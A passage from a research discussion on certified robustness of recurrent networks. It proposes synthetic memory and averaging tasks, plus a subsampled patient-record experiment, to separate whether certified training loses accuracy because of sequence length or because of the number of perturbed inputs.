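None of these results isolates the effect of sequence length. The text classifiers probably take inputs of similar length, the patient records differ in both forecasting distance and number of readings, and the bounds from Kim and colleagues concern single layers, not the accuracy of trained networks. There is hardly any evidence on how much a guarantee reduces a controller's reward.

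Researchers could separate the effects with an artificial task whose solution they know. The first number in a sequence would determine the label, and the network would have to remember it through T irrelevant numbers. An attacker could change only the first number. One memory cell that copies its value at every step solves this task, and IBP is exact for it, so the best possible clean and certified accuracy would not depend on T. Researchers would train the same network normally, adversarially and with certified bounds for values of T from 1 to 1,000. If accuracy fell as T grew only under certified training, the training method would be causing the loss, and more steps would be making it larger.

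A second task would test the effect of the number of changed inputs. Every number in the sequence could change by up to ε, and the label would depend on their average. Shifting all T numbers by ε in the same direction moves the average by ε, whatever the length of the sequence. If the averages had the same distribution for every T, robustness would be equally difficult at every length. A memory cell that adds up the numbers needs no weights of opposite sign, so IBP is exact here too. A loss in this task but not in the first would come from the growing number of uncertain inputs.

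Researchers could make the same comparison with the patient records. They could fix the forecasting distance and the period that the network sees, and give it every reading, every second reading or every fourth. Fewer readings would also make forecasts worse under normal training, so they would need to compare the difference in error between normal and certified training at each number of readings. If that difference grew with the number of readings while the difference between normal and adversarial training stayed the same, looser bounds would be the likely cause, as Zeqiri and colleagues suspect.
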